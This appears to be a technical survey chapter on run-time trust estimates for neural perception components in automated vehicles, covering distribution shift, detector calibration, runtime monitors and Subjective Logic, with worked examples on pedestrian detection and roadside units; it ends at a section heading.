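# Run-time trust estimates for learned components in safety-critical systems

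## Why learned components need a trust estimate while they run

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, that engineers have fitted to data instead of programming with rules. Many learned components now run inside cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world, such as cars, drones and surgical robots. A network that detects pedestrians in camera images can fail without raising an error. It still produces output in the usual format, and the rest of the machine keeps running.

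A run-time trust estimate is meant to catch this. It consists of a figure, maintained while the machine operates, for how far the machine can rely on the component, and a measure of how much evidence supports that figure. Subjective Logic, a calculus, represents both in a single "opinion", which divides its weight among belief, disbelief and missing evidence. Most published work concerns automated driving, and results from a car's camera may not apply to a drone or a robot.

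### A pedestrian detector and an emergency brake

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses an automated emergency brake to illustrate the safety problem, and a simple version of it serves as the running example here. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a detector network. For each image, the network returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("person") and a score between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes that score below a fixed threshold and adds the rest to a model of the surroundings, which holds the position and motion of every nearby object. A decision module works out whether the car is about to hit someone. If so, it overrides the driver and brakes.

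If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car brakes hard in moving traffic, which can also hurt people. The car therefore cannot treat every doubt about the detector as a reason to stop.

### Why a good test result does not settle the matter

Before releasing a pedestrian detector, the manufacturer runs it on images in which people have marked every pedestrian. Comparing the detector's boxes with these marks, called the ground truth, gives its recall (the share of real pedestrians it finds) and its precision (the share of its boxes that contain a pedestrian). Both figures measure performance on the test images, and they apply to a later drive only to the extent that the scenes on that drive resemble those images.

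A distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in operation. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025) argue in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* that engineers should expect such shifts in normal use, because traffic changes over time and includes many different rare situations.

Detectors can miss many more pedestrians in conditions they were not trained on. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them without retraining in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, one of the stronger detectors, found 55% of the labelled pedestrians in clear daylight, 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night. (The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so weather was not the only difference.)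 Its precision for pedestrians was almost the same by day (0.75) and at night (0.74). The night-time detections were therefore about as reliable as the daytime ones, but there were fewer of them. Undetected pedestrians are missing from the decision module's input, as if the street were emptier.

An average failure rate can hide conditions in which a learned component fails much more often. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object to safety arguments that give such a component one global failure rate, since a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy rain makes up 2% of all driving, and that a pedestrian detector fails in 20% of cases there and in 0.6% of cases elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is about 1%, far below the 20% that applies when someone crosses the road in heavy rain.

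More testing helps, but some of the conditions that matter are ones no engineer thought to test. Rueß and Burton describe the road as an open context, an environment that nobody can specify completely in advance.

A car on the road has no labels for the pedestrians in its live images, so it cannot tell when it has missed one or compute its own recall. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) chose a score threshold on clear-day images so that their detector would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought the misses back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds also requires the car to know which condition it is in, and the camera-only weather estimators they tried could not reliably identify fog.

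### Why the network's own score is not enough

The network attaches a score to each box, and a low score could serve as a warning. The score is a form of predictive uncertainty, the network's own estimate of how uncertain one output is. To be useful as a probability, it has to be calibrated, which *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains as meaning that boxes with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. The survey notes that calibration often fails under distribution shift, so wrong boxes can get high scores and right boxes can get low ones.

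A simpler problem for the emergency brake is that a pedestrian the network never boxed has no score. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran a general-purpose detector on two driving datasets with the threshold set to 0.001, so that even detections with very low scores counted. Of 6,000 marked pedestrians in each dataset, 27% in one and 21% in the other still had no matching box. A detector trained for driving might do better, but no method that uses only the scores can recover a pedestrian who has no box.

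This also explains why, in the weather experiment, YOLO11m had a slightly lower calibration error at night, when it missed nearly two in three pedestrians, than in clear daylight. Mahin and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which groups boxes by score, compares the average score in each group with the share of boxes that were correct, and averages the gaps. Over all object classes, YOLO11m's error was 0.021 in clear daylight and 0.014 at night. The measure covers only the boxes the network produced, so it does not count missed people. Other designs had badly calibrated scores in all conditions. The error of DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, rose from 0.44 by day to 0.58 at night. The measure ignores the sign of each gap, so the scores could have been too high or too low.

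Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog of increasing density to 1,000 photographs. They asked five small vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images) to name an object inside a red box from four options, so guessing gives 25%. When visibility was down to about 2 metres, four of the models were no better than guessing, yet the average probability they gave their chosen answer was still between 0.68 and 0.84. The fifth model was underconfident throughout. These models are not pedestrian detectors and the fog was artificial, so the numbers do not transfer to a braking system that relies on one. But they show that a network's confidence can stay high when the image no longer contains the information it needs.

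Fauzan and Surya also checked a standard set of fog images for testing robustness. Its five levels of severity corresponded to visibilities between 55 and 110 metres, where the models still did almost as well as on clear images. Accuracy collapsed only at around 12 to 16 metres, so a developer who relied on the standard test would have missed the problem.

Developers can correct confidence scores after training, but the correction is based on data that may not match the conditions the system meets in use. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), standard corrections reduced the calibration error but did worse under distribution shift. The underlying predictor judged from images whether a system would stay safe. Its ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones also fell, from 0.944 on familiar images to 0.68 on dark ones, on a scale where 1 is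 perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### Monitors, self-assessments and a case from the road

The car therefore needs evidence beyond the score. A monitor is a check that runs beside a component and reports evidence of whether that component is working correctly. It might compare the camera's boxes with radar echoes, or measure how blurred the image is. A self-assessment is the system's run-time estimate of how well one of its components is working, based on one or more monitors.

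A component's self-assessment can also fail. Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, and Tesla gave it a "degradation detection" function to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the function failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency was still investigating in July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so its concerns about both the self-assessment and the underlying detector are not yet findings.

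### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Can the car trust its pedestrian detector?" may mean any of the following:

1. Is this output right?
2. Is the component working well at present?
3. Does the safety case still hold?

Each output is right or wrong for a particular image. For example, if a component labels a box around a figure at the kerb as a person, the output is right only if the box contains a person.

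Ullrich and colleagues argue for judging a learned component over a period of time rather than at single moments, because the machine around it is moving. Missing a pedestrian in one video frame may not affect braking if the component detects them in the frames before and after. But at 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during two seconds of misses.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can stop being valid after release. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) attribute this to shifts in the data and to changes in the system or its surroundings that break the argument's assumptions. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. One claim in its safety case rests on a test in which the detector found 2,334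 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. They attach a safety performance indicator to the claim, which is a measured quantity with a threshold that the system violates by crossing it. The indicator here is the share of nearby cones that the detector misses. A simulator supplies the cones' true positions, which a real car would have to get from another source.

Whether one output is correct, whether the detector is working well, and whether its safety case holds are separate questions. The detector may box one pedestrian correctly on a night when it misses most of the others. It may also miss one pedestrian while working as well as it ever does, and the safety case may already allow for that, since no safety case promises zero misses. The safety case may also be flawed while the detector is working well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes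 how a distribution shift can invalidate the calibration behind a threshold that the system uses at run time without immediately making operation unsafe.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds. The first kind checks whether the machine is within the operating conditions it was designed for, which bears mostly on the safety case. The second looks for input unlike the training data, and the third looks for signs that the network itself is failing. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliar input a rough proxy for error at best, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about an ordinary one.

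A run-time trust estimate mainly assesses whether the component is currently working well. It is based partly on checks of individual outputs, and its results can strengthen or weaken the safety case.

### What "trust" means here, and two ways of not knowing

Here, trust means a system's estimate of a component's reliability, rather than trust in the everyday sense, which a driver can feel even towards a very poor system. Ullrich and colleagues treat trust in terms of how uncertain the learned component's reliability is, so that a controller can calculate with it. This fits Herd, Kelly and Trapp's definition of reliability as the probability that a safety-relevant component behaves correctly in a given situation. They distinguish reliability from performance, their term for task measures such as recall.

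A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a monitor has checked one detector 10 times in fog and found it right 8 times, while another detector has passed 800 of 1,000 checks. Both have a success rate of 80%, but if the checks are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97% for the first detector and from 77% to 82% for the second. The first detector's reliability is therefore still largely uncertain, whereas there is good evidence that the second is mediocre. Consecutive camera images show nearly the same scene, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

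Engineers call randomness in the world aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Sensor noise is random, so further checks will not remove it. Uncertainty about how well a detector works in fog is epistemic. It shrinks with every check made in fog, but new uncertainty arises when the car meets a condition that nobody has checked. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites earlier work on automated driving that handles aleatory uncertainty at design time and epistemic uncertainty during operation. The two are not always easy to separate in practice. When a pedestrian is half hidden by a parked van, the uncertainty can seem random if the car has only a camera, but adding a radar might remove it.

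A car has reason to stop relying on its detector in fog if the detector is known to perform poorly there, but if there is too little evidence to tell, it may be better for the car to slow down and gather more.

### From evidence to action

A trust estimate for the pedestrian detector is based on evidence from monitors outside the network, the network's own outputs, and tests before release. The car turns each piece of evidence into an opinion about the detector, then fuses these opinions into one, taking care not to count the same evidence twice when two monitors have examined the same image. It updates the result as new images arrive, because a judgement formed in daylight is of little use an hour after dark. The car then has to act on the estimate by slowing down or by switching to a fallback, which is a simpler function or safe manoeuvre that does not need the detector. Engineers also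 have to test the estimate on drives where they know what the detector missed.

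## How Subjective Logic represents belief and missing evidence

In Subjective Logic, an opinion about a statement that is either true or false is called a binomial opinion and consists of four numbers. For the emergency brake, the statement could be "the pedestrian detector will pass its next check". Belief (b) is the share of the opinion in favour of the statement, disbelief (d) is the share against it, and the uncertainty mass (u) is the share that goes to neither side because evidence is missing. These three numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability that engineers assign to the statement before they have any evidence.

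The brake's decision module may need a single probability. An opinion reduces to one, the projected probability:

P = b + a·u

The formula multiplies the uncertainty mass u by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. An opinion with no evidence is called vacuous. Its u is 1, so P equals the base rate.

### From counts to an opinion

Suppose a monitor has checked the detector and recorded r passes and s failures. The opinion is then:

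b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, a constant that sets how fast the uncertainty mass shrinks as evidence arrives. It works like adding W imaginary checks to the real ones and counting a fraction *a* of the imaginary checks as passes. In *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang sets W to 2, the usual value for yes-or-no questions.

With W = 2 and a = 0.5, nine passes and one failure give belief b = 9/12 = 0.75, disbelief d = 1/12 = 0.083 and uncertainty u = 2/12 = 0.167. The projected probability P is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.83. This is below the observed pass rate of 90% because the two imaginary checks count as one pass and one failure. After 900 passes and 100 failures, the observed pass rate is still 90%, but u has fallen to 0.002 and P has risen to 0.90.

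| Passes | Failures | b | d | u | P | 95% range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

(The ranges come from the Beta distribution, explained below.)

A detector that nobody has checked and one with 500 passes and 500 failures both have P = 0.5, but ten more passes would raise P to 0.92 for the unchecked detector and to only 0.505 for the tested one. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is conflict within the evidence. The unchecked detector has only vacuity, and the tested one has almost only dissonance. A low uncertainty mass therefore means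 that there is a lot of evidence, whether or not it is favourable.

The rule can also convert an opinion back into evidence, using r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u. An engineer who writes down the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from experience is claiming as much evidence as 16 passes and 2 failures. This conversion is a useful check on opinions that do not come from counts.

The base rate, a, matters most when there is little evidence. After nine passes and one failure, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces P from 0.83 to 0.77, and raising it to 0.9 increases P to 0.90. After 900 passes and 100 failures, the same changes move P by less than 0.001, although even a shift that small can matter when failures are very rare.

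A larger prior weight W slows learning. With W = 10, nine passes and one failure give u = 0.5 and P = 0.70. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that W influences the precision of an opinion. The uncertainty masses of two systems are therefore comparable only if both use the same W.

The rule treats every check as separate, equally relevant evidence. If a car sees one pedestrian in a hundred consecutive images, u is 0.02 if it counts each image as a check and 0.67 if it counts them all as one encounter. Driving from daylight into fog does not raise u either, because the daylight checks stay in the count unless the system removes or discounts them.

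### The matching Beta distribution

Every opinion with some uncertainty mass corresponds to a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its height at a success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), where:

α = r + a·W, β = s + (1 − a)·W

The mean of the distribution, α/(α + β), equals the projected probability P. The sum α + β equals W/u, so for a given P, the distribution narrows as the uncertainty mass u decreases.

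With W = 2 and a = 0.5, an opinion without evidence corresponds to Beta(1, 1), a flat distribution in which every success rate is equally plausible. A detector with nine passes and one failure gets Beta(10, 2), and one with 900 passes and 100 failures gets Beta(901, 101). If the brake requires a success rate of at least 0.8, both detectors have a projected probability above that threshold. However, the chance that the true rate is below 0.8 is 32% for the first detector and practically zero for the second.

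The width of the curve depends on P as well as on the uncertainty mass u, because the variance is P(1 − P)/(W/u + 1). Five passes and five failures give the same u (0.167) as nine passes and one failure, but the standard deviation is 0.14 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Herd and Heinemann distinguish first-order confidence, which is the share of the opinion committed to belief or disbelief, from second-order confidence, which is high when the Beta distribution is narrow.

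### More than two outcomes

A check of the detector can have more than two outcomes. The detector might box a pedestrian correctly, miss the pedestrian, or box the pedestrian with the wrong label. A multinomial opinion has a belief and a base rate for each outcome, and a single uncertainty mass. The beliefs and the uncertainty mass add up to 1, and so do the base rates. As before, the belief in an outcome is its count divided by the sum of the total count and W.

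The matching distribution is the Dirichlet, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It describes how plausible each possible set of outcome probabilities is. Its parameter for outcome i is αᵢ = rᵢ + aᵢ·W, where rᵢ is the number of times outcome i occurred.

Suppose 20 checks produce 16 correct boxes, 3 misses and 1 wrong label, and each outcome has a base rate of one third. With W = 2, the beliefs are 0.727, 0.136 and 0.045, and u is 0.091. With W = 3, u rises to 0.130 on the same evidence.

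Choosing W = 3 here makes the starting distribution flat, because W then equals the number of outcomes, provided the base rates are equal. With W = 2 and three outcomes, the distribution favours sets of probabilities in which one outcome dominates. Müller, Griebel and colleagues (2019) also set W to the number of outcomes in *Subjective Logic-based Identification of Markov Chains and Its Application to CAV's Safety*. They estimated the reliability of a mobile radio link that sent an automated car a model of a partly hidden junction. Their method sorts data packets into those that arrive correctly at once, those that need one correction and those that need more. If the estimate is poor, the car can stop relying on the link.

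### Origins in Dempster–Shafer theory

The uncertainty mass comes from Dempster–Shafer theory. Arthur Dempster began the theory in the 1960s with a model of upper and lower probabilities, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of "works" and "fails" must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows belief mass on the pair "works or fails" as a whole. This mass favours neither outcome, so it can represent ignorance.

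In Shafer's theory, belief in a statement equals the opinion's belief mass, b. The statement's plausibility equals b + u, where u is the uncertainty mass, because plausibility includes everything that does not count against the statement. For nine passes and one failure, belief is 0.75 and plausibility is 0.92. Shafer's theory also has a rule for combining sources, which can give strange results when the sources conflict sharply.

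Audun Jøsang had the idea for Subjective Logic in 1996 during doctoral research, while looking for a formal way to represent trust. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) argues that a probability of 0.5 cannot express ignorance, because it is an informative claim that both outcomes are equally likely. Jøsang added base rates to the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, which made the one-to-one match with Beta and Dirichlet distributions possible.

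Subjective opinions include ordinary logic and ordinary probability as special cases. In *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), an opinion with b = 1 is equivalent to "true", one with d = 1 to "false", and one with b + d = 1 to an ordinary probability. Under the counting rule, u reaches 0 only with infinite evidence. Jøsang concludes that practical opinions should always keep some uncertainty mass.

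### Is an opinion only a Beta distribution in other notation?

A statistician could object that none of this is new. A standard Bayesian analysis of the detector can start from a Beta prior with parameters a·W and (1 − a)·W. If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing r passes and s failures is proportional to p^r × (1−p)^s. Multiplying the prior by this probability gives a Beta distribution with parameters r + a·W and s + (1 − a)·W, the same distribution that matches the opinion. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) derives it this way. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (Zennaro, Ivanovska and Jøsang, 2018) accepts that opinions can be seen as standard distributions with different parameters.

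The objection is correct for a single detector with a record of passes and failures. Updating the opinion is ordinary Bayesian updating, and writing the result as b, d and u does not make it more accurate.

Subjective Logic's notation shows how much of an estimate rests on prior assumptions, which a Beta distribution alone does not. Nine passes and one failure, with prior weight W = 2 and base rate a = 0.5, give Beta(10, 2). One pass and one failure, with W = 10 and a = 0.9, give the same distribution and the same projected probability of 0.83. But the uncertainty mass is 0.167 in the first case and 0.833 in the second, where most of the estimate comes from an optimistic assumption. A safety engineer would want to know this. A Bayesian who records the prior next to the counts would know it too, so the notation's advantage is convenience.

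Lance Kaplan, who wrote the foreword to Jøsang's book, favors the Bayesian approach to reasoning about uncertainty. Kaplan noted that simulations can show whether Bayesian methods perform as expected, but knew of no similar statistical verification for belief theories. Subjective Logic attracted Kaplan because it is linked to Dirichlet distributions and has operators that quickly approximate Bayesian reasoning about uncertain probabilities. If the notation adds little, the case for Subjective Logic depends largely on how useful and accurate those operators are.

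### What the operators add

An operator takes one or more opinions and produces a new one. Negation swaps b and d and replaces a with 1 − a, so an opinion that the detector will pass becomes an opinion that it will fail. Multiplication gives an opinion on whether two independent statements are both true. Fusion operators combine several sources' opinions about the same statement, and trust discounting weakens an opinion from an unreliable source. Engineers can use these operators to derive an opinion about a whole system from opinions about its parts, and the result still reflects the missing evidence.

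Subjective Logic's operators are also fast. Multiplying two opinions, for example, takes a small, fixed number of arithmetic steps. When an exact formula is impractical, the usual alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random success rates from each distribution, combines them and records how the results spread. That can be slow for a car that must update many estimates while driving.

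The cost is accuracy. Negation is exact, but multiplication usually is not. Suppose braking requires both the detector and a tracking module, which follows each pedestrian from image to image. Each has passed nine checks and failed one, and their failures are independent. In a rearranged form of Jøsang's formulas, the opinion that both work is:

P = P₁·P₂, a = a₁·a₂, d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁·d₂, u = (1 − d − P)/(1 − a), b = 1 − d − u

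The result is b = 0.646, d = 0.160 and u = 0.194, with a base rate of 0.25. The projected probability is 0.69, which is exactly 0.833 squared, but the spread is too wide. The Beta distribution that matches the new opinion has a standard deviation of 0.137, compared with 0.122 for the true distribution of the product, so the opinion is too cautious. If each module had passed one check and failed nine, the opinion would instead be overconfident, with a standard deviation of 0.025 compared with a true value of 0.027.

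The error arises because the product of two Beta-distributed quantities does not generally follow a Beta distribution, while a binomial opinion can represent only a Beta distribution. Jøsang notes in *Belief Calculus* that the operators preserve the correct projected probability, but that the distribution corresponding to a derived opinion may not be exact.

Zennaro and colleagues measured the error by multiplying random pairs of opinions and comparing the results with Monte Carlo simulations. The operator's distribution typically overlapped with the simulated one by about 90%, though this varied a lot from pair to pair. The error grew slightly as they multiplied more opinions, up to five. They also tried a simple alternative, which computes the exact mean and variance of the product and uses the Beta distribution with that mean and variance. It overlapped by about 95% and needed just as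 little computation. Both methods are faster than simulation, so speed is not a reason to prefer Subjective Logic's multiplication over this alternative.

### Deduction and longer calculations

Deduction deals with statements whose probability depends on a condition. If the detector's reliability depends on fog, ordinary probability gives:

P(works) = P(fog) × P(works in fog) + P(no fog) × P(works without fog)

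Deduction replaces each probability on the right-hand side with an opinion and produces an opinion about whether the detector works. Herd and colleagues use a multinomial version in CUBICS.

Here too, the projected probability is right but the spread is approximate. Suppose extensive tests have shown that the detector succeeds 50% of the time in fog and 90% of the time in clear air. The car has a vacuous opinion, with a base rate of 0.5, about how much of its route will be foggy. If every share of fog is equally plausible, the overall success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Deduction gives the correct mean of 0.7. But no opinion can represent this spread exactly, because a Beta distribution with finite parameters always covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it gives some weight to success rates that the tests have ruled out.

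*Reasoning under uncertainty*, a conference paper on this operator, develops alternatives that match the variance of the exact Bayesian result, so the uncertainty mass again reflects the true spread. The shape of the distribution can still differ from the exact one.

Errors can also build up over a longer calculation. Cerutti and colleagues tested several methods on a standard problem in which friends influence one another to smoke. They chose the true probabilities at random and had each method estimate, from a limited number of observations, how likely each person was to smoke or have asthma. With 100 observations, the typical error of the Subjective Logic operators was 0.052, compared with 0.035 for the team's own method. The operators' results implied an error of 0.049, which slightly understated the actual error. With 10 observations, they implied an error of 0.106, but the actual error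 was 0.120.

Cerutti and colleagues' own method keeps track of how intermediate results depend on one another, but the version of Subjective Logic in the test treated them as independent, even when they came from the same inputs. A car that multiplies opinions about a detector and a tracker has the same problem if both depend on one camera, since a dirty lens can make both fail at once. Cerutti and colleagues also point out that the order of the operands can affect the result's uncertainty mass, though not its projected probability.

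## Evidence from checks outside the network

The counting rule turns passes and failures into an opinion, but a car on the road has no labelled images to show whether the detector passed or failed. It has to compare the detector's output with other information, such as the physical size of a person, a radar echo, or a cyclist's actual position two seconds later.

These checks don't need access to the network's internals, so they work on a detector whose supplier keeps the design secret, and engineers can keep using them after retraining it. Monitors that read a network's internal activations lack both advantages (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 2025).

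### From an error to a count

Most checks produce a continuous error, such as a distance in metres. The simplest way to turn it into a pass or a failure is to apply a threshold, as Herd, Heinemann and colleagues do in their traffic-cone example. Their monitor counts a simulated camera frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones, and as a pass otherwise. Every ten frames, it converts the counts into an opinion.

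A threshold discards information, so a frame in which the detector misses four of ten cones counts as much in its favour as one in which it finds all ten. The cone monitor also passes every frame that contains no cones, which strengthens belief in the detector even though it had nothing to detect. Leaving such frames out of the count would avoid this.

Counts do not have to be whole numbers, so a serious failure can count as several failures and a weak pass as a fraction of a pass. Alternatively, the system can sort the errors into bins, which gives a multinomial opinion with one belief per bin. It can then measure how much this opinion differs from one that describes normal behaviour.

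### Physical plausibility

A box around a pedestrian implies a physical height, which is the box's height in pixels times the distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 170 pixels high implies a height of 1.7 metres at a distance of 10 metres, but 6.8 metres at 40 metres. A check could pass boxes with implied heights between 0.8 and 2.2 metres and fail all others. It would still pass a 1.7-metre signpost that the detector had mislabelled as a person.

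*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes a more elaborate check for a network that estimates a nearby vehicle's position, size and heading from radar. The check calculates the echoes such a vehicle should produce, allowing for its hidden sides and turning wheels. It then rotates the estimated box in 1° steps, up to 10° either way, and picks the angle at which the expected and measured echoes match best.

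Engert and colleagues use this angle to correct the heading, not to form an opinion. On 1,192 test frames, the correction reduced the share of heading errors of 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%. The check could instead produce evidence by counting a failure whenever its best angle differs from the network's by more than a set tolerance. That tolerance cannot be small, because the check's best angle was off by 3.35° on average even when it started from the true heading, and the network's own average error on the test frames was only 3.50°. The recordings also all show the same test car, indoors, from a stationary radar.

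A plausibility check can examine only the objects that the detector reports. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no bounding box, so the check records neither a pass nor a failure.

### Agreement with a second sensor

A second sensor can reveal objects that the detector misses. If the radar tracks something in the car's path, the check can count a pass when the detector has a box there and a failure when it does not. The count will be wrong if the radar echo is false or comes from an object the detector isn't meant to find, such as a bollard.

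Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, show how much such a comparison depends on its threshold. On their instrumented golf cart, the radar located obstacles and a camera had to confirm each one before the cart braked. The camera stage measured the share of edge pixels in the image region where the radar had placed the obstacle, and confirmed the obstacle if that share reached a threshold. It used no neural network. One of the researchers labelled 317 of these regions by hand to test the camera stage.

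| Minimum share of edge pixels | Real obstacles confirmed | Regions without an obstacle wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 158 of 159 | 80 of 158 |
| 8% | 130 of 159 | 24 of 158 |

The cart used the lower threshold because missing an obstacle is worse than stopping needlessly. It braked in all 33 staged scenarios with a threat, but also in all three where the objects were outside its path. The lower threshold would be a bad choice for assessing a pedestrian detector, because about half of the regions without an obstacle would count as misses even though the detector was right to report nothing there. A trust estimate may therefore need a different threshold from the one used for braking.

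The second sensor can also belong to another vehicle. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) considers connected vehicles that share maps, divided into cells, of their surroundings. Where two vehicles see the same area, they should agree on which cells are occupied, and the number of conflicting cells indicates how serious a contradiction is. But one missed van can make many cells conflict, so counting each cell as a separate failure would overstate the evidence.

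Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if they tend to fail together, because an agreement check detects no conflict when both miss a pedestrian. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined neural networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions. It concluded that engineers cannot assume the networks' errors are independent, even when the networks use different data. The result does not directly apply to cameras and radar, which differ more from each other than two views of a digit do.

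### Comparing a prediction with what happens

If a component predicts traffic, the car can test it by comparing its predictions with what happens later. Suppose a network predicts that a cyclist will be 12 metres ahead in two seconds, give or take 1 metre. Two seconds later, the car measures the distance, and the prediction passes if that distance is between 11 and 13 metres. The prediction's own range serves as the threshold. The drawback is that the car can't check a prediction until the predicted moment arrives.

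The width of the range determines the pass rate a good predictor should achieve. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the range extends one standard deviation either way, a perfectly calibrated predictor passes about 68% of the time. Its projected probability should therefore settle near 0.68, and a car with a trust threshold near 1 would wrongly classify it as untrustworthy.

### Four tests of a roadside unit

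*A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (Müller, Gabb and Buchholz, 2019) combines several such checks at a city crossing where buildings block an automated vehicle's view of the side road. Laser scanners on poles observe the crossing, and a roadside unit sends the vehicle a list of the road users they detect. The vehicle applies four tests to decide how much to rely on this list. The tests use only the unit's output, so they would work the same way whether or not a neural network produced it.

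In the prediction test, the unit predicts where each road user will go, with a range of one standard deviation either way. The vehicle later draws a line through the positions the unit measured. A predicted range passes if the line crosses it and fails otherwise. Because successive predictions for the same car are not independent, the vehicle scales down belief and disbelief and moves the difference to the uncertainty mass. In one example, the predictions assumed constant speed but the observed car braked, and the estimated reliability fell to about 60%. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 68% with ranges this narrow, so 60% is less alarming than it sounds.

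**Map test.** When engineers install the unit, they record where road users normally appear across each lane. They sort these positions into bins and store the result in the vehicle's map as a reference opinion. As the vehicle approaches, it builds a second opinion from the positions it receives and compares the two using the degree of conflict:

DC = ½ · Σ|P₁(x) − P₂(x)| · (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

The formula sums the differences between the two projected probabilities over all bins x. The last two factors reduce the result if either opinion is based on little evidence.

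If the degree of conflict is below a threshold, the vehicle records a pass but gives it little weight. It starts from the opinion for one pass (b = 1/3, u = 2/3) and multiplies the belief by 0.1. Converted back into evidence, this is 0.07 of a pass, so about 15 agreements equal one ordinary pass. If the conflict is above the threshold, the vehicle multiplies belief and uncertainty by one minus the degree of conflict and adds the amount removed to disbelief. For example, a conflict of 0.3 changes the opinion (b, d, u) from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.42, 0.37, 0.21).

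In the **perception test**, the vehicle compares the list with what its own laser scanner detects. It counts a pass for each detected object that is close enough to one on the list. If there is no match, the unit has missed something, and the vehicle counts a failure with extra weight *w*, which gives a disbelief of d = w/(W + w). With W = 2 and w = 5, a single miss gives d = 0.71, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary failure.

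The localization test uses the vehicle's own entry, which should appear on the unit's list. The vehicle knows its position precisely from satellite positioning and measures the distance between that position and the listed one. The test passes if the distance is less than three times the sum of the standard deviations that the vehicle and the unit state for the two positions. A larger distance suggests that the unit understates its errors, and the vehicle counts a weighted failure. The test works even when the crossing is otherwise empty.

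The prediction and map tests can provide evidence early, but they rely on the unit's own data, so a unit that never detected bicycles could pass both. The other two tests use independent information, but only once the vehicle is close to the crossing. Müller and colleagues account for these differences when they fuse the four opinions into one.

Müller and colleagues evaluated the method on 14 approaches to one crossing, recorded on two days. They classified the unit by hand as working correctly in seven and faulty in the other seven. They had left out the sensors that normally cover a blind spot in the middle of the crossing, so the recordings contained real misses. In one, the vehicle detected a bicycle that was not on the unit's list. The perception test's estimate dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as correct reports followed. The recordings contained no map errors, so they simulated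 them by shifting the unit's data eastwards. With a shift of 2.25 metres, road users appeared to be driving over houses, and the map test's estimate fell to zero.

The final estimate was above 85% in all seven correct recordings and below 75% in all seven faulty ones. The sample is small, though, and a method that missed a third of all faults would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven. The experiment also did not test whether a unit rated at 85% is right 85% of the time.

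### Comparing localization sources with one another

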